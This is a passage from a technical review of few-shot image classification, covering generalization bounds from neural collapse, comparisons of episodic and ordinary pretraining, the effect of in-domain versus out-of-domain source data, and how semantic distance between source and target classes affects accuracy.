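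In their longer paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) report that V on the target classes levelled off above 1. At that level, the general bound for a 5-way 1-shot task is over 100 times too large to be useful. Actual accuracy on miniImageNet was 61% with one example per class and 75% with five. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst possible shape of scatter, and real features are far from that.

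The measurements are more useful as a ranking. In runs with 64 source classes, accuracy on the target classes peaked at about the point in training when V on those classes was lowest, around update 16,000 for one dataset and 20,000 for miniImageNet. After that, V gradually rose and accuracy declined slightly as the network began to overfit the source classes.

The 2022 paper also fixes a flaw in the original argument. If the population contains infinitely many classes and the features are bounded, some class means must lie arbitrarily close together. The average of V can then be infinite even though the classifier almost never has to separate those classes. Galanti and colleagues avoid this by bounding the few-shot error directly from the source classes, but their bound has large constants. One term contains 14,200 divided by the square root of the number of source classes, which is about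 450 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its multiplying factors make it larger still. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

More collapse can also make transfer worse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) compared networks saved at different points in training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that networks with more collapse on their training images did worse on new tasks. In the extreme case of perfect collapse, a network maps every dog to the same point, so its features can't be used to tell breeds apart.

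This is compatible with the results of Galanti and colleagues, because they link accuracy to clustering of the target classes, and the source classes can collapse further without improving that clustering. However, it means an engineer cannot choose a backbone by looking for the strongest collapse on the training set.

Recent work replaces total variance with the part that affects decisions. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) study backbones that learn from unlabelled images, for example by matching altered copies of the same image. Nothing in this training pushes the total scatter within a class to shrink, so they measure a class's variance only along the line between its mean and the mean of the rival class, and divide it by the squared distance between the two means.

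In the 64-feature example this directional variance is 1/16, against a V of 4, because 63 of the features vary at right angles to the line between the classes. If the class means are known exactly, an error can occur only when the query lies more than halfway along that line towards the other class. The error is therefore at most four times the directional variance. In the example this bound is 25%, and the true error is 2.3%. Luthra and colleagues prove that lowering the factor of four requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

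They trained four kinds of self-supervised network on miniImageNet for 1,000 passes through the data. The directional variance dropped from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, while total V fell only modestly. They also tested their bound on two-class tasks with ready-made backbones. At moderate numbers of examples, it was below the 50% error of random guessing, whereas a 2025 bound by Luthra and colleagues stayed above 50%.

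This is a better account of how the geometry of the features determines the error, but it has limits for few-shot classification. The bound requires at least 10 examples per class, so it doesn't cover the usual 1-shot and 5-shot tasks. With few examples it still depends on total variance, because the errors in the centroids come from every dimension. For the 64-feature example, the bound allows an error of up to 63% even with 1,000 examples per class. The image-only backbones in the test were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the miniImageNet images, so only the labels of these classes were new to the networks. Luthra and colleagues measure the geometry directly on the target classes, so their result doesn't address why source classes should produce it.

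Sutton, Gorban and Tyukin (2022), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Learning from Few Examples*, study adding one new class to a working classifier, using the average of the class's few examples and without assuming a population of classes. They show that this is likely to succeed when the new class is well separated from the old data, its points lie close together and they spread evenly in all directions around their centre. With an even spread, the errors of individual examples point in unrelated directions and largely cancel in the average, so a class can cover a large, irregular region and still be learnable. These conditions concern the features of the new class, and the theorem does not establish which kinds of pretraining satisfy them.

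### Ordinary against episodic training on the same classes

The theory gives reasons to expect ordinary training to work, but experiments are needed to show whether it works as well as episodic training, and the early ones were unfair. Chen and colleagues point out that published baselines could be much too weak, for example because researchers had trained them without data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes that add variety to the training images).

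They reimplemented four episodic methods, Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, MAML and Relation Networks (which use a small network to learn how to compare images), and trained them alongside Baseline and Baseline++ with the same augmentation. Their tests included one on miniImageNet and one on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 100 species as source classes and 50 as target classes. They trained the episodic methods on 60,000 episodes for 1-shot tasks and 40,000 for 5-shot tasks, trained the baselines for 400 passes through the source images, and averaged every result over 600 test tasks.

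Baseline++ was competitive with the best episodic methods on both datasets. With four convolutional layers, methods designed to reduce variation within classes had an advantage, but with deeper backbones the differences between all the methods became much smaller. This may be because a deep network already clusters its classes under ordinary training, so a special loss helps less. Many of the early results favoring episodic training came from four-layer networks. When the methods were trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, ordinary training outperformed episodic training.

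Tian and colleagues made the strongest claim for features in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification: A Good Embedding Is All You Need?* (2020). They trained an ordinary classifier on all the source classes and fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features of the support set. In a second version, they used distillation, training a new copy of the network to imitate the output of the first. Galanti and colleagues reproduce Tian's results next to those of episodic methods. The fairest comparison is with MetaOptNet, because both use a 12-layer ResNet. MetaOptNet trains its backbone on episodes so that a linear classifier fitted to the support set does well on the queries. The table gives accuracy on 5-way tasks.

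| Dataset | Examples per class | MetaOptNet (episodic) | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 62.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 78.6% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 72.0% | 71.5% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 84.2% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| FC-100 | 1 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 44.6% |
| FC-100 | 5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 60.9% |

Without distillation, the two kinds of training perform about equally with one example per class, and the differences on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS are within the margin of error. With five examples per class, ordinary training leads by 1 to 4 points. Distillation adds up to 3 more points, but it is an extra stage of training that MetaOptNet did not have. The results come from different papers with different training recipes, so a lead of a point or two could reflect tuning.

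Every method scores much lower on FC-100. FC-100 and CIFAR-FS divide the same 100 classes of small photographs, but CIFAR-FS splits them at random, while FC-100 keeps whole groups of related classes on one side of the split. FC-100 therefore breaks the assumption of a common population, but the drop of about 30 points cannot be attributed to this alone. Its tasks are also harder because its 20 target classes come from only four groups, so every 5-way task includes at least two classes from the same group.

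*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) uses a cleaner design that varies the pretraining and the test-time classifier separately. It trains a four-layer network on miniImageNet in three ways and combines each trained network with the same set of test-time methods.

| Pretraining | Matching Networks rule | Nearest centroid | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
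| Prototypical Networks (episodic) | 48.5% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 60.9% |
| MAML (episodic) | 53.7% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary classification | 54.7% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 65.1% |

Ordinary training gave the best features whichever method followed it. It outperformed Prototypical Networks even under the nearest-centroid rule, which they are trained to use. Its lead over MAML was 3.5 points with that rule but almost nothing after fine-tuning, which suggests that further training can make up for some differences in the starting features.

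These results are the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues found with a network of the same depth, where episodic training beat ordinary training. The difference is likely due to a weak baseline in the older experiment, since recipes differed so much at the time. The newer result deserves more weight because ordinary training does better whichever test-time method is used.

Laenen and Bertinetto's non-episodic training, which beat their best Prototypical Networks, is also consistent with this view. Its loss is not an ordinary classification loss either, so the result is more direct evidence against episodic training than for a standard output layer.

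### Adding episodes to ordinary pretraining

Episodic training might still be useful as a second stage. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) trains an ordinary classifier, then trains its backbone further on episodes with a nearest-centroid rule based on cosine similarity. During this second stage, accuracy kept rising on tasks built from the source classes without a matching gain on the target classes.

The training had fitted the features more closely to the particular source classes, a form of overfitting at the level of classes. The theory of Galanti and colleagues would predict this, since the number of source classes limits how well clustering carries over to new classes, and drawing more episodes does not add classes.

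In the 2023 comparison, a 12-layer ResNet trained with Meta-Baseline reached 67.3% with the nearest-centroid rule. The same architecture reached 58.9% when trained as a Matching Network and 59.7% when trained with MAML. The best of these three methods thus began with ordinary classification, although it also used episodes.

### Both families on one benchmark

Most of these tests use small images and small networks. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* evaluated the best systems of 2021 from both families on a benchmark that combines Meta-Dataset and the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. Meta-Dataset has varied few-shot tasks from eight image collections. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 18 classification problems with 1,000 labelled images each, so it tests transfer with modest rather than tiny amounts of data.

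Big Transfer, a 101-layer ResNet at three times the usual width, represented the ordinary approach. It learns to classify a large image collection and then trains further on each support set. The episodic systems included Prototypical Networks; a MAML variant whose output layer starts from class centroids; and CrossTransformers, which compare regions of the query image with matching regions of the support images.

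Big Transfer had the highest average accuracy on both halves. When every system trained on ImageNet alone, it was at least 3.5 points ahead on Meta-Dataset and 10.4 points ahead on the other half. With larger pretraining collections, up to 300 million images, the leads grew to 7.8 and 14.4 points.

Much of that came from scale. The episodic systems used ResNets with 18 or 34 layers, partly because episodes are hard to scale up. The network has to process the whole support set, up to 500 images in Meta-Dataset, before it can compute the loss on the queries, and engineers cannot easily split that work between processors as they do with ordinary batches. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore shrank Big Transfer to 18 layers and 126 by 126 pixel images. CrossTransformers and another system, SUR, then led on Meta-Dataset, but the shrunken Big Transfer still beat both on the other half of the benchmark.

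That result is weaker evidence for episodic training than it seems. SUR is a feature-transfer method that trains a separate backbone on each source collection by ordinary classification and uses the support set only to weight each backbone's features. CrossTransformers do train on episodes, but they had 34 layers and images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the comparison with the shrunken Big Transfer was not equal either. A 50-layer Big Transfer with the larger images, also trained only on ImageNet, scored 1.7 points higher than CrossTransformers on Meta-Dataset.

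Big Transfer also trains the whole backbone on each support set. Its success supports ordinary pretraining but isn't evidence that frozen features are enough.

### Where episodic methods still win

The clearest wins for an episodic method are in the same benchmark. CrossTransformers trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images beat the large Big Transfer model trained on 300 million images on Omniglot (handwritten characters), QuickDraw (quick sketches) and photographs of traffic signs. Making the Big Transfer model bigger lowered its accuracy on Omniglot. These images look little like ordinary photographs, but their distance from the training data does not fully explain the wins, because the other half of the benchmark shows no general advantage for episodic methods on unusual tasks.

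The CrossTransformers results are also hard to credit to episodic training alone. Unlike Big Transfer, CrossTransformers compare image regions, which may suit characters and signs, where the position of each stroke matters. In half of their training episodes, the network also learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, which encourages features that go beyond the source labels. No result here separates the effects of these ingredients from the effect of episodic training.

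Miranda and colleagues found a small advantage for MAML on more varied datasets, which supports episodic training more directly. The MAML variant in the combined benchmark was also competitive with ordinary transfer on specialised images such as medical scans and satellite photographs, though it fell behind on the other types of task.

A decisive experiment would train the same architecture on the same source images with and without episodes, using equal computing time, augmentation and tuning effort. It would include an architecture such as CrossTransformers trained without episodes, to separate the effect of its region-by-region comparison from that of episodic training. Each backbone would be tested on the same target tasks with several test-time methods, including, for backbones trained with episodes, the method used in those episodes. The experiment would need several network sizes,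 because Chen and colleagues found that the ranking changes with depth. It would also need at least two splits of the classes, one random and one that puts whole branches of the semantic hierarchy in the target set.

If a learning procedure transfers, the episodic model, using its own procedure, should outperform an ordinary classifier with a simple rule on top, and its lead should hold as the target classes become more distant. If only features transfer, the ordinary classifier should do at least as well at every distance.

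## The view that similar training data does most of the work

Most experiments that compare episodic with ordinary training take their source and target classes from the same collection, such as miniImageNet. The high scores of both methods could therefore come mainly from the similarity between the training and test images.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation. They call pretraining in-domain when the source classes come from the target's own dataset, and out-of-domain when the source is a different dataset, with different classes and a different distribution of images. Standard benchmarks use in-domain pretraining. They argue that few users could do the same, because people who lack labelled images of the target classes usually lack labelled images of neighbouring classes too. For example, a museum with five labelled examples of each sign in an unfamiliar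 script is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of other signs from it.

### Eight datasets, each as source and target

The study, from September 2026, uses eight datasets. Two contain everyday photographs (miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS) and four contain written characters (Omniglot, Greek letters, Egyptian hieroglyphs and Chinese characters from historical documents). The other two contain music notation and medical scans. The smallest has 11 classes and the largest 1,623. Each dataset serves in turn as the target, with the other seven as possible outside sources.

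All the methods were metric-based, meaning that they classify by comparing feature vectors: Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks. The tasks had 5 or 20 classes with 1, 5 or 10 examples of each. Pretraining lasted 4,000 episodes, and every result is an average over five runs with 4,000 test episodes each. There were four ways to prepare the network:

- **No pretraining.** The network starts from random weights and trains only on the support set of each task.
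- **In-domain pretraining**, on other classes of the target dataset.
- **Supervised out-of-domain pretraining**, on a different dataset with its labels.
- **Label-free out-of-domain pretraining**, on a different dataset without its labels.

The table gives the gain in accuracy over no pretraining, in percentage points. The out-of-domain column averages over the outside sources.

| Target | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain | Gap | Share of the gain kept out-of-domain |
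|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight datasets | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 | 71% |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 | 78% |
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 | 80% |

On the five datasets of scripts and music notation, in-domain pretraining gained about 37 to 46 points. If the overall figures are simple averages over the eight targets, the gap on the six non-photographic datasets averages about 12 points.

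The choice of outside source also made a large difference. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, pretraining on Omniglot's own classes reached 62.3%, while the seven outside sources averaged 43.4%. On 20-way 5-shot tasks, in-domain pretraining reached 61.7% and the outside sources ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best outside source beat Omniglot's own classes by 11 points. Omniglot has 20 images per class, while the Greek and Chinese collections average 1,494 and 908, so a large collection of another script may be a better source than a small collection of the same kind.

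Out-of-domain pretraining helped less on harder tasks, with an average gain of 23.64 points in 5-way tasks and 10 in 20-way tasks. In the 20-way tasks on photographs, it did worse than no pretraining.

### What "optimistic bias" means

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues define the optimistic bias of in-domain pretraining as its gain minus the gain from out-of-domain pretraining. Both gains use the same baseline, so the bias equals the difference in performance between the two kinds of pretraining, which averages 9.66 points.

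Whether "bias" is the right word depends on who is using the benchmark. A wildlife survey may have thousands of photographs of common species and want to add some rare ones. Those photographs are in-domain data, so the standard benchmark is a fair model of its problem. The same benchmark would overestimate the accuracy the museum can expect.

### An inequality borrowed from domain adaptation

To explain the gap, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues use an inequality modelled on the theory of domain adaptation:

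R_tgt(θ) ≲ R_src(θ) + ½ disc(f(X_src), f(X_tgt)) + λ

R_tgt(θ) is the average loss on the query images of target tasks, for a network with weights θ. The three terms on the right are:

- **The source risk, R_src(θ)**, which is the same average for tasks built from the source classes. It is low if the network learned its training tasks well, whether or not the source resembles the target.
- **The discrepancy, disc**, which measures how differently the backbone's features are distributed for source images X_src and target images X_tgt. One classical version, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) sets out, takes two classifiers from an allowed family and compares how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The discrepancy is the largest difference that any pair of classifiers produces.
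- **The joint error, λ**, which is the error that remains for the best single predictor on both domains together. Adapting the network to the support set may reduce it.

On this view, in-domain pretraining has the advantage because the discrepancy between the pretraining classes and the new classes is small when both come from one dataset, even though they share no labels.

The inequality is a guide, not a proved bound. Ben-David and colleagues proved the original theorem in 2010 for a single classifier that faces the same labelling problem in two domains. In few-shot classification the labels differ, and each support set produces a new classifier. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues acknowledge that the classical bounds do not directly cover this case, and write ≲ instead of ≤. They do not compute the discrepancy or the joint error in their experiments.

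The joint error is the harder of the two to set aside. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's warning that when it is large, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. The joint error also changes with the backbone, as *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out. For example, a backbone that gives every image the same features reduces the discrepancy to zero. In a 5-way task, however, the classifier can then only guess, so its error is 80% on each domain and the joint error is 160%. Adding the source error gives a bound of 240%, which is useless because no classifier's target error can exceed 100%. Making source and target features similar therefore helps only if they still separate the classes.

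Even a valid upper bound would not show that a larger discrepancy causes more errors, because the actual error may lie far below the bound.

### Adapting to the support set

All the gains above come from networks that did not train further on the target task. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained network on the support set, using 3,000 small practice episodes drawn from the same few labelled images. With one example per class, the support and query images in a practice episode must be the same image.

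| Average gain from adaptation, in points | 1 example | 10 examples | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After out-of-domain pretraining | 3.80 | 10.15 | 7.69 |
| After in-domain pretraining | −0.45 | 3.19 | 1.37 |

Adaptation helped much more after out-of-domain pretraining, where the features needed more correction. The largest gain was 17 points, on medical scans with 10 examples per class. Adding these gains to the earlier ones shrinks the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain pretraining from 9.7 points to about 3.3.

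The exact figures depend on how one averages. Over all source–target pairs, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues report out-of-domain gains of 20.35 points before adaptation and 27.97 after it, which reduces the in-domain advantage from about 13 points to about 7. With either average, adapting on a few labelled images removes roughly 6 points of that advantage.

### Pretraining without source labels

The study also tested two ways of building episodes from unlabelled images. The first groups the source images into clusters by appearance and treats each cluster as a class. More clusters worked better, and 1,000 was the best of the four numbers tested. The second treats each image as its own class. A 5-way 5-shot episode then uses five images, with five altered copies of each (slightly cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured) as the support set and the originals as the queries.

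With adaptation, the second method gained 27.71 points, almost as much as the 27.97 from labelled pretraining. Clustering gained 24.98. Users can therefore use any collection of images as a source.

In the second method, the network never learns that two different photographs show the same kind of thing. If it does as well as a network that learned the source classes from their labels, knowledge of those classes probably contributed little to transfer, at least between domains this far apart. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues did not try label-free pretraining in-domain, where the source classes are closer to the target and their labels might be more useful.

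### Predicting the best source in advance

Because the outside sources differ so much, it would help to pick a good one without pretraining on all of them. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues computed several similarity measures for every pair of datasets, including differences in brightness and number of classes, the overlap between their features, and how well a network trained to reconstruct the target's support images could reconstruct the source images. No single measure correlated strongly with the gain from pretraining. They then used factor analysis to merge related measures into a few scores and kept the one that correlated best with the gains, at 0.75.

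When the source for each target was chosen using this score, its gain was a median of only 1.37 points below the gain from the best possible source.

This result is promising but probably too favourable. The score was chosen using the observed gains, and the paper describes no separate targets for testing that choice. Eight datasets give only 56 source–target pairs, so a score that fits them well may do worse on a ninth dataset. A much simpler rule, which prefers a source from the same broad category (such as another set of handwritten characters), had a median difference of 2.41 points. Music notation, hieroglyphs and medical scans are each alone in their category, so the rule cannot distinguish between candidate sources for those three targets.

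### Weaknesses of the study

The networks in this study performed poorly by the standards of the field. With in-domain pretraining, they reached 62.3% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, while Snell and colleagues reached 98.8% in 2017 with a network of four convolutional blocks. Low image resolution cannot explain the difference on Omniglot, because Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used 40 by 40 pixel images for all datasets and Snell and colleagues used 28 by 28. Short training is a more likely cause, since the networks trained for 4,000 episodes, a fifteenth of the number Chen and colleagues used for 1-shot tasks. Snell and colleagues also trained on 60 classes at a time and added rotated copies of the characters, which gave them 4,800 source classes.

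The out-of-domain average of 43.4% is barely above the 41.7% that Vinyals and colleagues obtained on such tasks by comparing raw pixels. Better training would raise both figures and could widen or narrow the gap between them.

Small image size matters more for photographs. A robin and a house finch are hard to tell apart at 40 by 40 pixels, and in-domain pretraining gained only 10 points on miniImageNet. With a gain that small, the gap between the two kinds of pretraining could hardly be large, so the gap of 2 to 3 points on photographs may be due more to the networks than to the photographs.

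Still, most of the few-shot literature uses photographs, and supporters of general features can fairly reply that the claimed bias almost disappears there. The shares in the table above partly counter this reply. Out-of-domain pretraining lost 20 to 22% of the gain on photographs and 29% over all datasets, so the relative difference is much smaller than the difference in points suggests.

The choice of methods may also have exaggerated the gap. *Dataset Bias in Few-shot Image Recognition* (2020) argues that metric-based methods need source classes that are highly relevant to the target, while methods that update their weights for each task depend less on that relevance. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested only metric-based methods, and their adaptation results fit that argument.

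Finally, the study does not test few-shot classification with a large pretrained backbone. It uses DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images, only to measure the similarity between datasets. Most people with a few-shot problem today would start from a network like that, so they would not have to choose between pretraining on 64 classes of miniImageNet and pretraining on a set of Greek letters.

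### The same pattern in stronger networks

Two other studies let us check whether the in-domain advantage persists with better training. Both use the Meta-Dataset benchmark and compare pretraining on ImageNet's source classes alone with pretraining on source classes from eight collections, including most of the target collections. Both kinds of pretraining are tested on the same new classes.

Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, trained ordinary few-shot methods, and the table shows their results for Prototypical Networks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, started from a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They trained it further on episodes and fine-tuned it on each support set.

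| Target collection | Prototypical Networks, ImageNet only | Prototypical Networks, eight collections | Vision transformer, ImageNet only | Vision transformer, eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 60.0% | 79.6% | 80.7% | 91.8% |
| Aircraft | 53.1% | 71.1% | 76.8% | 88.3% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 49.0% | 64.9% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Fungi | 39.7% | 40.3% | 54.8% | 74.2% |
| Birds | 68.8% | 67.0% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
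| Textures | 66.6% | 65.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Flowers | 85.3% | 86.9% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

In both studies, in-domain classes greatly improved accuracy on characters, sketches and aircraft but hardly improved it on textures and flowers. This agrees with Galan-Cuenca and colleagues. The extra collections also add variety, but variety alone seems to help little. Accuracy changed by about a point or less on two further collections, of traffic signs and everyday scenes, which contributed no source classes in either case.

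On photographs of fungi and birds, Prototypical Networks showed no clear gain from in-domain classes, but the much stronger transformer gained 19 points on fungi and 6 on birds. A small in-domain advantage on photographs can therefore come from a network too weak to use the extra classes, which is one possible explanation for the 2-point gap on miniImageNet.

Hu and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-FS, where further training on the source classes raised the transformer's 5-way 1-shot accuracy from 59.1% to 81.1%. The same training on miniImageNet, whose images come from ImageNet, raised accuracy from 88.8% to 93.1%, although there was less room for improvement. CIFAR-FS images are tiny and blurry, so the network had more to learn about them.

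Evidence from outside classification also supports this view. In *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains*, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2021) ran more than 2,000 transfer experiments on tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth, at normal image sizes. They found that the kind of image was the most important factor in whether a source dataset helped. The best sources included the target's kind of image, and a source that also covered many other kinds did only slightly worse.

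That last finding also supports the opposing view, because it suggests that a broad enough source can substitute for a similar one. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pretrained networks on ten datasets, with at most 10 examples per class. Apart from an older ResNet-50, the networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images all averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, whatever their design or training method. DINOv2 averaged 85.3%. On aircraft it reached 70.3%, while no network trained on that ImageNet set exceeded 57.7%. Luo and colleagues did not pretrain on other classes from the target datasets, so their results don't show how much doing so would further improve a network like DINOv2.

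### Separating similarity from size

The repeated gains on aircraft, sketches and fungi are evidence for the similarity view. Other findings suggest that general features matter more. Out-of-domain pretraining kept 71% of the gain even with weak networks, adaptation recovered much of the rest, and larger pretraining sets help on nearly every target. Both views remain possible as long as nobody has separated the effect of a source's similarity from the effect of its size. In the 2026 study, changing the source changes the kind of image, the meaning of the classes, the number of classes and the number of images together.

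In one set of experiments, Mensink and colleagues avoided part of this problem by limiting every source to 1,500 images, so that the sources differed in kind but hardly in size. They did this only for image segmentation. A version for few-shot classification could keep the target classes fixed, say 50 species of fungi, and compare equally large sources: other fungi from the same collection, plants from a different collection, photographs of furniture, and sketches. Researchers would train each network to convergence at normal resolution, once from random weights and once from a large pretrained backbone, and test it with both frozen features and fine-tuning. If accuracy depends mainly on similarity, it should fall steadily from the first source to the last, even with the large backbone. If it depends mainly on general features, the differences between sources should shrink as the backbone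 improves.

The experiment should also record which few-shot method wins with each source, since researchers use these benchmarks mainly to compare methods. If the same method wins with every source, the benchmarks overstate accuracy but still identify the better method. Results from Hu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the winner stays the same. With their pretrained transformer, plain Prototypical Networks reached 81.1% on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, ahead of two more elaborate methods, MetaQDA at 77.2% and MetaOptNet at 70.2%.

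## What semantic distance costs when the images are of the same kind

Several groups have tried to isolate the effect of semantic distance by keeping to ordinary photographs, mostly from ImageNet, and changing only which classes are source and which are target. Accuracy nearly always falls as the target classes become less similar in meaning to the source classes. It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to distance, because distant target classes often form harder tasks as well.

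### Two halves of ImageNet

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes an early test that divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, first at random and then by meaning. Each random half had 500 classes and about 645,000 images. ImageNet has 13 members of the cat family, from tabby cat to cheetah, so a random half contains six or seven of them on average, and a network trained on one half learns features that help with the cats in the other.

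The split by meaning put man-made things in one group (551 classes) and natural things in the other (449). Yosinski and colleagues based most of the assignments on WordNet, where 522 classes come under "artifact" and 410 under "organism". They assigned the other 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and strawberries with the natural ones.

They then tested how well features from one half served the other:

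1. Train an eight-layer network on the source half.
2. Copy its first n layers and freeze them.
3. Give the remaining layers random weights and train them on the target half.
4. Subtract the result from the accuracy of a network trained on the target half from the start.

With seven layers frozen and only the output layer new, accuracy dropped by 8 points when transferring between random halves and by 25 points when transferring between man-made and natural things. The subtraction in step 4 means that a target half that is harder to classify does not count as a loss, so the 17-point difference is a fairly clean measure of how much accuracy this network lost because of semantic distance.

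The loss of accuracy grew with the number of frozen layers, and faster for the split by meaning. Between random halves, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly. These layers detect edges and patches of colour, which are useful for any photograph. Later layers respond to more specific features, and reusing them lowers accuracy more.

Part of the loss in the middle layers came from splitting the network, not from the change of classes. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze layers from a network trained on the *same* half of the classes and retrained the layers above. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network near layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training and the new upper layers could not relearn that adjustment. This effect had nearly vanished by layer 7, so the losses there come from features specific to the source classes.

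Features from the distant half still worked far better than random ones. With random weights in the first three or more layers, accuracy was close to chance.

These results come from ordinary transfer, with around 1,300 target images per class. For transfer between random halves, fine-tuning the copied layers removed the whole loss, and networks that kept at least five copied layers ended up 2.1 points better than networks trained on the target half alone. Fine-tuning can do much less with only one or five images per class. Yosinski and colleagues reported fine-tuning only for the random halves, so their results do not show whether it also closes the 25-point gap.

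### Holding out the dogs

Vinyals and colleagues ran a few-shot test of the same kind. They removed 118 classes from ImageNet, pretrained on the rest and drew 5-way 1-shot tasks from the removed classes. In one version they chose the 118 classes at random, and in the other they removed all 118 breeds of dog.

| 5-way 1-shot accuracy | Random classes held out | Dogs held out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 42.0% | 41.4% |
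| Ordinary classifier, frozen features | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Matching Networks | 93.2% | 58.8% |
| Classifier trained on all classes, including the targets | about 99% | about 99% |

The ordinary classifier lost 28 points and Matching Networks lost 34. The randomly mixed training episodes that Vinyals and colleagues blamed cannot be the main reason for the drop, because the ordinary classifier lost almost as much without training on episodes.

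Two other things changed between the columns. The source classes no longer included any dogs, which is a change in distance. The tasks also became fine-grained, because all five classes were now breeds of dog. Dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so only about 11% of tasks built from random classes contain two or more of them. The test covers two of the four possible combinations:

| | Source classes include other breeds | Source classes include no dogs |
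|---|---|---|
| Target tasks mix all kinds of classes | 93.2% | Not tested |
| Target tasks contain only breeds of dog | Not tested | 58.8% |

If a network trained on half of the breeds also did badly on five breeds from the other half, most of the loss in accuracy would come from the difficulty of the task. If it did well, most would come from semantic distance.

The first and last rows of the results do not settle this. Raw pixels give equally poor results on both kinds of task, but that does not show how hard the tasks are for a good backbone. The classifier trained on all classes can tell the breeds apart, but it had hundreds of labelled photographs of each breed.

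### Finer tasks at no distance

Meta-Dataset makes it possible to change the difficulty of a task without changing the semantic distance. Triantafillou and colleagues split the ImageNet part of WordNet into 712 source classes, 158 validation classes under "carnivore" and 130 target classes under "device".

Each ImageNet episode uses the classes beneath one concept in the hierarchy, chosen from concepts that have between 5 and 392 classes. If the concept has more than 50, the episode uses 50 of them at random. A concept low in the hierarchy gives a fine-grained task, such as distinguishing several kinds of snake. A concept near the top gives a mixture of very different things.

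They then compared accuracy across episodes from different heights. On episodes built from the source classes, accuracy tended to be lower for the finer tasks. The networks had trained on these classes, so the semantic distance is zero and the drop in accuracy can only come from the tasks. On the target classes they found no trend, which they attributed to too little variety in the "device" branch.

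Part of the dogs' 28 to 34 points is therefore very likely unrelated to semantic distance. This analysis doesn't show how large that part is, because the network was trained on the source classes, and fine distinctions between new classes could be even harder.

### Random splits and splits by group

Two widely used benchmarks build semantic distance into their design. tieredImageNet is a 608-class subset of ImageNet that keeps whole branches of WordNet on one side of the split. FC100 likewise splits CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, by group. The 100 classes form 20 groups of five, one of which consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. Twelve groups serve as source classes, four as validation classes and four as target classes.

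A random split of the same photographs shows what the grouping costs. Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, trained the same networks on both kinds of split. These are their results for ordinary classification training followed by a nearest-centroid rule on 5-way tasks:

| Photographs | Split | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | Random | 52.4% | 69.2% |
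| CIFAR100 | By group (FC100) | 36.6% | 51.2% |
| tieredImageNet | Random | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| tieredImageNet | By branch (the standard split) | 66.8% | 82.5% |

The grouping lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points on CIFAR100 but by only 4 to 5 on tieredImageNet. The accuracy of Prototypical Networks fell further on tieredImageNet, by 7.8 points with one example per class. The tieredImageNet experiments used a deeper network, larger images and many more source classes, any of which could have made the features more general.

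Splitting by group, as FC100 does, has the same problem as holding out the dogs. Each target class has four fellow members of its group among the other 99 classes. In a random split with 60 source classes, on average 4 × 60/99 of these, or about 2.4, are source classes, while in FC100 none are. Each of the ten pairs of classes in a 5-way task has a 4/99 chance of coming from one group in the random split. In FC100 the chance is 4/19, because the 20 target classes fill four groups.

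| Average number | Random split | FC100 |
|---|---|---|
| Source classes from the same group as a target class | 2.4 | 0 |
| Pairs from the same group in a 5-way task | 0.4 | 2.1 |

A target class in FC100 no longer has any closely related source classes, and it must be distinguished from about five times as many similar classes. Together, these two changes cause the drop of 16 to 18 points.

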